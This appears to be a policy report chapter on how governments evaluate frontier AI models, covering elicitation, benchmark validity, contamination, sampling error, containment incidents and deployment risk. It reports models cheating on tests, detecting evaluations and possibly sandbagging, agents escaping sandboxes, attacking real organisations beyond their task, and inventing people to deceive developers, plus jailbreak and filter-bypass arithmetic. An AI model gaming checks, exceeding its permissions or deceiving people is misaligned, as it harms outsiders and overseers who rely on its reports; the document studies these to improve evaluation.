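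UK AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and its protocol is a checklist meant to make it more scientific. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a small pilot, and keep the test material separate from anything they used to tune the prompts. They look for gross failures and fix them, check that the model is using its tools properly, and keep trying prompts until they run out of ideas that help. They also write up techniques that did not work so that colleagues do not repeat them. The checklist does not settle when to stop, because a team may run out of ideas long before it has found everything the model can do.

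One way to test a team's skill at elicitation is to give it a model whose ability is already known. *The Elicitation Game* does this with models that researchers trained to hide an ability until the user enters a password. Testers must bring out the ability without the password, and the researchers can see how much of it they recovered. A government could test its own evaluators this way before relying on their reports. Passing would be encouraging, but a model trained to hide an ability may behave differently from one whose abilities nobody has discovered yet.

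Stronger elicitation is not always more realistic. UK AISI points out that attackers differ in how well they write prompts, how much they know about the subject and how much computing power they can afford. A score that took six researchers a month to reach may be good evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could do with the model, but much weaker evidence of what a teenager could do. It helps to report two results, one from a simple prompt and one using every technique the team could think of, and to state which kind of user each represents.

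### Running the tests and reading the transcripts

A team with a working test on one laptop still has to run it hundreds of times on many models. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides the infrastructure for this into five layers: a framework for writing and scoring tests, isolation for running untrusted code, a controlled connection to the companies' models, a platform for researchers to work on, and enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models. UK AISI says every team that attempts serious evaluation tends to build much of this from scratch, and hardly anyone documents it.

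A government setting up a new institute can borrow most of the testing software. UK AISI's testing framework, Inspect, has been free to use since 2024, along with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a private evaluation organisation, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. The new institute still needs engineers who can keep the software running and tell when a result is caused by the test setup rather than the model.

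These engineers also decide where to spend a limited budget. The AI Security Institute, working with the testing company Irregular, found that recent models show their cyber abilities only when given large budgets of tokens, the fragments of text models read and write. Tasks differ in how many runs they need, and the institute has published a tool that keeps testing tasks with uncertain results and stops testing those with precise enough results.

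Every run leaves a transcript, a record of what the agent wrote and did. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Final scores alone would not show this. Transcripts also show why a model failed. It may have refused, its tools may have crashed, it may have run out of computing budget, or it may not have known what to do. Only the last is good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

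Sorting the runs can change the result substantially. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 50 runs, or 20%. A reader finds that two of the successes were cheating, 12 of the failures were refusals and eight were crashes. Excluding these leaves eight successes in 28 runs, or about 29%. It would be better still to repair the tools, get a version of the model that refuses less and rerun the tests, because the excluded runs may have been on unusually hard tasks.

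Evaluations can produce more transcripts than anyone can read. UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) mentions thousands, and a single one can cover many hours of an agent's work. The institute has built software that searches them for suspicious passages and lets experts check its interpretation against the original. Experts are still needed because the software finds only what somebody thought to look for, and it takes a security specialist to see that an odd command was clever.

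### What a low score proves

A low score covers only what the testers tried, so they should write "with these tools and this budget, the model completed eight of 28 runs" rather than "the model cannot reliably do this", and list what they did not try. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have repeatedly drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Testers should therefore date each low score and test old models again when someone finds a better technique.

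Evaluators are most tempted to overstate their findings when the officials reading the report want a yes or no. Writing the plan down in advance helps, because the team then cannot quietly leave out the settings that gave awkward results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering evaluations beforehand and reporting them afterwards. Two of its authors work at the EU AI Office. The international network of institutes finished its first joint guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

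A model may recognise a test and act differently because of it, which is a harder problem that good reporting does not solve. Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In April the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent into one of its sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the research there. The agent therefore had the information it would need to behave differently in the sandbox than elsewhere, but this does not show that it would have done so.

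Even a small chance that a model will recognise a test and hold back makes a low score weaker evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. Suppose officials think, before testing, that there is a 50% chance a model has a dangerous ability, and their test misses the ability one time in ten. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 9%. Suppose a capable model also has a one-in-five chance of recognising the test and holding back. The test then misses the ability 28% of the time ($0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1$), and the chance that a model that fails has the ability is about 22%.

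More runs would not necessarily bring the 22% down. The rule that 50 failures put the success rate below 6% assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model holds back whenever it recognises a test, it may fail all 50 for the same reason. High scores do not have this weakness, because holding back cannot make a model succeed at a task it is unable to do. Evaluators can best respond by making the test harder to tell from real use and looking for other evidence, such as signals from inside the model if the developer allows it. The institute has compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

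### Containment

More realistic tests are also harder to keep safe. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that an agent that can run any code could put critical systems at risk during a test, so evaluators run its actions inside a sandbox. In 2026, several of the most experienced testers failed to keep their agents away from real systems.

The failures had different causes. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI disclosed in July that agents in one of its own tests had exploited weaknesses in the testing environment and taken benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Those agents had escaped their sandbox. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three in which its models had reached the internet from outside firms' testing environments and broken into real organisations' systems, which it blamed on misconfigured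 environments.

OpenAI described a similar failure at Irregular, which had meant to keep its tests off the internet. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the model was told it had no internet access, but the invented name of its target happened to match that of a real website, and the model attacked that website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the company unintentionally left internet access open.

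UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers the British case, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks across 122 runs. UK AISI had turned off the developers' cyber filters and deliberately given the agents the internet access a real attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

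Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, across nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These are not reliable rates for the two models. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The overall figure of 10 in 122 also can't be compared with Anthropic's three in 141,000, because the British agents had internet access from the start.

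UK AISI acknowledges that it was partly responsible. Errors in some of the task instructions gave the agents reason to think they could not succeed without going beyond the task. UK AISI had also not told them not to target real people, because this had seemed unnecessary with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit the risk quickly enough. However, some agents acted the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI is also unsure how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional. This uncertainty makes it hard to say what the behaviour would mean outside a test, just as it makes a low score weaker evidence.

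The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the alert did not come until 28 July. The team then stopped the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving one of the testing systems, rather than from anyone watching the test. A security engineer on the evaluation team might have caught the activity days earlier.

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive and a co-author of Gekker and colleagues' paper, argues in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that tests of this kind have to match the real threat as closely as possible, which for some models may mean controlled internet access. His company sells such tests, but he has a point, because an agent that cannot download its usual tools will probably score below its true ability.

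Testing a model on a simulated internet avoids the danger to outsiders. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to The Next Web, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Simulation seems the better choice wherever it is good enough, but a capable model may notice that the websites are fake. Evaluators have to weigh the safety of outsiders against the realism of the test, so they need people who understand both.

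*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from NIST (CAISI's parent body) and the security agencies NSA and CISA, describes some of what this takes. It tells testers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. It advises them to give an agent only the access its task requires, state the task's limits in its instructions, and have a quick way to shut it down. They should also try out these controls and rehearse for incidents in advance. Most of this is ordinary security practice, but treating the system being tested as a possible intruder is new.

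UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, added monitoring during the runs and changed how it designs tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It could resume most of its work only around the start of October. Poor containment therefore disrupts a government's evaluations as well as endangering outsiders, and the pause may come just as a new model is due.

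Containment may soon matter earlier in a model's development. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, UK AISI warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier models, and that risks were now appearing while companies were still developing them. A government test shortly before release would come too late to prevent an attack by an agent during training. The institute wants to work out better practices with developers rather than impose them.

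## What does it take to interpret a benchmark result?

Officials often receive an evaluation as a single figure, such as "80% on SWE-bench Verified". To interpret it, they or their advisers need to know whether the test measures the ability it is named after, whether its tasks are sound, and whether the model had already seen the answers. They also need to know how much of the score could be due to luck and how well people would do on the same tasks. The harness and computing budget also affect scores, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

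### Construct validity

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning ability or hacking skill directly, so evaluators have to choose tasks that are supposed to call on the ability, then decide how to score them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers could not observe personality directly either.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school maths problems, as an example. GSM8K's creators wanted to measure reasoning, but a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic. A model that plans the right steps but multiplies wrongly gets no credit, so the creators gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but they are warier when people cite it as evidence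 of logical reasoning in general.

One way to check a test is to compare its scores with those from other tests. Scores on a good hacking test should track scores on other hacking tests more closely than scores on tests of something else. If a hacking test ranks models in exactly the same order as a general programming test, it may be measuring programming instead. Evaluators can also check whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. A hacking test that never requires the model to avoid detection leaves out part of what makes an intruder dangerous.

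Many benchmark papers give no evidence that their benchmark is valid. Bean and colleagues selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models from 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the selected papers. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. About 78% defined the ability they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 32% compared models with people, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

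These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the figure for statistics is so low that some disagreement among reviewers would hardly affect the conclusion. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may be better or worse.

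Governments have started to write guidance on this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to explain why the tasks represent it. It also warns that evaluators who use automatic marking may be tempted to test whatever a computer can easily mark. The guide is less useful to an official with a finished result, because it does not cover interpretation. It also leaves out uplift studies and most of the problems specific to testing agents, which matter a great deal for national security.

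### Faulty tasks: the SWE-bench audits

A well-chosen benchmark can still contain bad questions. SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether models can fix real software. Each task gives the model a fault reported in one of 12 open-source projects and the project's code from before the fault was fixed. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to check it, and succeeds only if the fix passes every test.

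OpenAI found many unfair tasks in the original SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. In 2024 it had software engineers check 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress. But by early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

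OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct fix did not need. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
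- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI audited only the 138 hard tasks and found 59.4% of them broken, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model could solve none of those 82 honestly, its highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models were already close to that, so a gain of two or three points was weak evidence of greater skill. The audit may also have missed tasks whose tests accept a bad fix, because models would usually pass those.

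OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, using an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, with 200 tasks judged broken (27.4% of the full set). In a separate review of the flagged tasks, with five engineers on each, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that roughly 30% of the full set is broken and withdraws its recommendation.

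The two audits are hard to compare because OpenAI picked the tasks to review in different ways. In the second audit, even the lower count found 27.4% of the tasks broken, yet the best model failed only 19.7%. The model must therefore have passed at least about 56 broken tasks, or 7.7% of the total. Some of those had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. On others, the model may have guessed what the tests required or already known it.

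### Contamination and copying

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test's questions or answers. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, and many benchmarks are public. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software.

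To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce an original fix or details of a task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task from its identification number alone. We can't tell from this how many points each model gained from memory. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, but it published examples that others can check and reported the same problem in its own model.

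Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so the errors may partly cancel out in a total score. They do not cancel out when models are compared, because a model that has memorized the required function name passes a test that a more skilful model fails.

A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied fixes from the projects' change histories. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had an agent read the full record of each run. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from looking up the fix. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

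These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, they show why counting copied answers is not enough. Copying accounted for about 55 points of the original score ($0.63 \times 87.1$), yet the score fell by only 14 points when copying became harder. The model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the copied tasks itself. Marking every copied answer as a failure would have given it a score of about 32%, which is far too low. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the test again.

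Contamination is harder to fix afterwards, because nobody can easily remove what a model has learned. Evaluators can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. On GSM8K, it dropped significantly. They can also keep questions secret. NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Government bodies are well placed to do this, since they can keep a test private for years and have no model of their own to promote. However, outsiders cannot check a secret test for the kinds of fault that OpenAI found.

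### Sampling error on "The Last Ones"

UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network, to see whether a model can carry out a long attack. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal login details, move between machines and finally take data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine stages. UK AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Each run is allowed up to 100 million tokens.

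Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

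It is tempting to say that the success rate doubled, but ten runs leave a lot of room for luck. The simple formula for the margin of error works badly with so few runs. After ten failures, for example, it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval is more reliable. If a model succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ runs, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

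where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10, this gives about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives about 31% to 83%. Both checkpoints could easily have a true success rate of 45%. If they did, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time.

More runs would narrow the intervals. The table shows what they would be if the two checkpoints kept succeeding 30% and 60% of the time.

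| Runs per checkpoint | Interval around 30% | Interval around 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11–60% | 31–83% |
| 50 | 19–44% | 46–72% |
| 100 | 22–40% | 50–69% |

If the true rates were 30% and 60%, about 42 runs of each checkpoint would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. That is up to 4.2 billion tokens per checkpoint, compared with 1 billion for ten runs. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect, and telling 50% from 60% would take nearly 400 of each checkpoint.

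UK AISI could get more information from each run by counting the steps completed. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32. But ten runs of 32 steps are not 320 separate observations, because an agent that gets stuck at step 12 also misses the steps after it. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier one had not completed that network. An improvement is therefore quite likely, but the results on "The Last Ones" are weak evidence for it.

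For some decisions, the difference between the two checkpoints hardly matters. The earlier one completed the whole attack in three runs, which proves it was already capable of it under these conditions. An attacker who can keep trying would probably succeed with either checkpoint. An official could decide whether to warn companies based on the earlier checkpoint's result alone, but would need many more runs to judge how fast models are improving.

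The official would also need to know which version of a model each score refers to. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the April version, and concluded that there was little difference between the two models.

### From one test to others like it

The intervals above cover only random variation between repeated runs on the same network and do not show how a model would do on a different one. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), which introduces the report NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger set of similar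 questions from which the test is a sample.

If a test has $m$ questions and the model tries each one $k$ times, the variance of its average score, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mk}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the chance of success varies between questions, and $\sigma_w^2$ measures how inconsistent the model is on the same question. Repeating the questions shrinks only the second term, so evaluators need more questions to shrink the first. Only the second term counts when estimating accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, so the margin of error is smaller. Two models may therefore differ clearly on those questions while the evidence is too weak to show which would do better on other similar questions.

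"The Last Ones" is a single network, so $m = 1$. Even a thousand runs on it would not shrink the first term, and nobody can estimate $\sigma_b^2$ from one network. An official who wants to know about corporate networks in general would learn more from ten runs on each of five networks than from 50 runs on one. But building a network is much harder than rerunning a test, and UK AISI had only two networks in spring 2026.

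The two kinds of variation also affect users differently. In an example NIST gives from tests of 22 frontier models, a group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. A model tended to get a given table question right every time or wrong every time, but it was more likely to change its answer about the same argument. Asking again would therefore help less with the tables. The average does not show this difference, which is important for anyone relying on an agent. Researchers at Princeton University raised the issue of agent reliability when NIST asked for comments on its benchmark guidance.

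CAISI wrote that guidance as a separate document, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. It recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). The practices are voluntary, but an official commissioning a test can apply them by requiring that each score come with a margin of error and a statement of which kind of accuracy it estimates.

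### Comparing models with people

A score of 60% could be excellent or poor, depending on how people do on the same tasks. Evaluators increasingly use human working time as a scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep working. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled person ten hours.

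The scale depends on good human data, which is expensive to collect. Human experts completed just over a third of UK AISI's short cyber tasks under timed conditions, and the completion times for the rest are estimates. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and few people attempted those. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set could not be used to find the limit of the model's ability. Evaluators call such a test saturated, because it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

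People and models also find different things difficult. NIST used the results of the 22 models to estimate the difficulty of questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science test. Its estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty ratings the question writers had assigned, though the writers may have misjudged some questions. It would still be unwise to assume that a model with a ten-hour horizon can do everything a person can do in less than ten hours.

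Cheating can completely distort a benchmark result. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons on software tasks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted partial solutions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

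The model's horizon depends heavily on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and the result is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate is too imprecise to show much about how capable the model is.

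The intervals also leave out the biggest source of doubt, which is how to detect and count cheating. The interval of 5 to 40 hours assumes that METR caught every case of cheating and was right to count each as a failure. The other two estimates fall outside it. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory might get a different result from the same tasks.

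METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores. The conclusion may well be right, but an official should know that it does not rest on the time horizon, and that OpenAI, the company under evaluation, supplied those other scores. OpenAI also had to approve METR's text before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

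### What to tell an official

A minister will not read a page of statistics, so the main sentence of a briefing has to state the result without exaggerating it. A bad sentence about "The Last Ones" would be:

> The new version of Mythos Preview is twice as good at hacking as the old one and can now take over company networks.

It treats three extra successes in ten runs as proof of an improvement. It also turns one simulated network into company networks in general, and the word "now" wrongly suggests that the old version could not complete the attack. A better sentence would be:

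On a simulated company network with no active defenders, the new version of Mythos Preview completed a full attack in 6 of 10 runs and the old version in 3. This shows that both versions can complete the attack, but not that the new one is better at it.

The minister's advisers also need to know that the agent started with access to the network, that it could use up to 100 million tokens per run, and that the 20 hours of human time is UK AISI's estimate, not a measurement. UK AISI expects that a larger token budget would raise the score further. The agent also faced no penalty for setting off security alerts, so the result does not show whether it could attack a well-defended system.

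The briefing should also cover whether anyone checked the transcripts for cheating and whether the model could have seen the test before. The second point may matter more for future models, because UK AISI has published a paper describing the network, and that paper could be in their training data. If a later model scores 9 out of 10, the evaluators should test it on a new network before reporting an improvement.

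## How do deployment conditions change the risk from a capability?

Whether a model's abilities cause harm depends partly on how the developer releases the model and who uses it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system's effects depend on its abilities, the actions it is allowed to take, its users and the safeguards around it.

The risk from a model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software depends on who can use it, even though its benchmark scores stay the same. If only 20 vetted security firms can use it, most of the flaws it finds will probably be fixed. If anyone with a credit card can use it, an extortion gang has to get past a filter and avoid losing its account. If anyone can download it, the gang faces neither obstacle.

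An evaluator can test some of these conditions directly but has to learn about others from the developer, which may not have decided its release plans. The table lists the main conditions.

| Condition | Evidence that would settle it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Customer records, identity checks, trials of how much different users gain | Threat analysts, trial researchers |
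| Tools and permissions | Test runs with each tool switched on and off | Software and security engineers |
| Safeguards | How long skilled attackers need to get past them | Red teamers |
| Computing budget | Success rates and costs at several budgets | Machine-learning engineers |
| Monitoring | Drills that measure how soon staff notice planted misuse | Security operations staff, auditors |
| Public weights | Attempts to remove the safeguards by retraining | Machine-learning researchers |
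| Defenders' preparedness | Repair times, network audits, emergency exercises | Penetration testers, network defenders; public health officials for biology |

### Access, tools and permissions

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level of cyber ability it calls critical. OpenAI plans for both malicious people using the model and the model taking actions nobody authorised. Limiting who can use the model mostly helps with malicious users, while limiting the model's tools and permissions helps with both dangers.

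Access can also vary within one product. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Evaluators should therefore test with both ordinary and flagged accounts, because the model behaves differently for each.

UK AISI's tests show how much risk depends on the tools a model has. The agents in its July 2026 incident had live internet access. Later that year, it tested newer, more capable models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the internet off. Those models were better able to attack outsiders but had no connection through which to do it. Customers of commercial products make similar choices, for example by letting an agent read company email but not send it.

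### Safeguards, monitoring and public weights

Safeguards have improved but can still be broken. The December 2025 press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from Britain's technology department (DSIT), says testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

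Monitoring can catch what a filter misses, such as a user who splits an attack into many innocent-looking requests. It also produces evidence about who misuses models. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Those analyses can cover only the misuse that the companies noticed, so a drill with planted misuse is a better test of the monitoring.

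Publishing a model's weights removes most of these controls. The developer can no longer close an account, see what users ask or withdraw the model, and users can strip out its refusals, as happened with GLM-5.2. Keeping the best models closed may therefore only delay the spread of their capabilities. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on the UK AI Security Institute's internal cyber evaluations, and the institute later found a narrower gap. That finding predates Mythos Preview's jump in ability, so it does not show how soon open-weight models will match the newest closed ones.

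### Repeated attempts against a filter

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 30% of attempts, and a filter blocks 95% of attempts, whether or not they would have worked. An attempt then succeeds with probability $p = 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.015$. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$.

| Attempts | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
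| 1 | 30% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 14% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 78% |

The filter usually stops someone who tries ten times, but an attacker has an even chance of getting past it at least once in 46 attempts and will probably succeed in a hundred.

This is why limits on repeated attempts matter. Suppose the provider closes an account after its third blocked request. An attacker with one account has about a 5% chance of succeeding before losing it ($1 - (0.95/0.965)^3$). With 30 accounts, the chance rises to about 76%. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the provider checks who opens accounts.

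Price is a weak limit on attackers. Successful runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost a median of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A hundred such runs would cost about $17,000, which a gang that extorts hospitals could probably afford. A larger budget pays for more runs and can also raise each run's chance of success.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts rarely are. A universal jailbreak bypasses the filter that otherwise stops 95% of attempts. An attacker who finds one has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in the next ten attempts, and so does anyone they share it with.

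Dependence can also make the risk lower than the table suggests. Suppose the filter always catches 19 of 20 ways of phrasing a request and never catches the twentieth. An attacker who picks one phrasing at random and sticks to it has at most a 5% chance of success, even after a hundred attempts. An attacker who tries all 20 gets past the filter within 20 attempts. The filter's average catch rate is 95% for both attackers, so red teamers should also report how long a persistent attacker takes to get through.

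The 30% success rate could be misleading in the same way. If it is an average over ten networks, and the model always breaks into three of them and never into the other seven, trying again on the same network makes no difference.

### How well defenders are prepared

UK AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity simulation Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker. The models had to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

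Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It had automatic protection but no human defenders, and some Windows security features were off. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that UK AISI had meant to shield. All 23 successful runs took place under these conditions so, like the runs on The Last Ones, they are weak evidence about other networks.

Many real networks are easier targets in other ways. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or could evade a capable security team. In 2024, 28% of the public sector's IT counted as "risky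 legacy" systems, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. An official in charge of such systems has more reason to worry about the result than a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

Preparedness includes how fast defenders can repair flaws. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC said the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers had shrunk to days. Haigh now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours. A new model can therefore raise the risk to an organisation that is slow to repair flaws, even if nothing changes at the organisation itself. The NCSC considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier out of date.

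Testing models on real products can narrow the gap between simulations and the defences people use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes such a test, which uses current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. On the test's easy challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 14%. A success shows that the model can exploit a flaw in a product, but not whether a particular hospital would notice the attack.

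### UK AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's September 2026 simulation tested whether GPT-6 Astra would go beyond its instructions. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a software supply-chain attack outside the scope of its task, corrupting a program that other people rely on so that the damage spreads to them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented people to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

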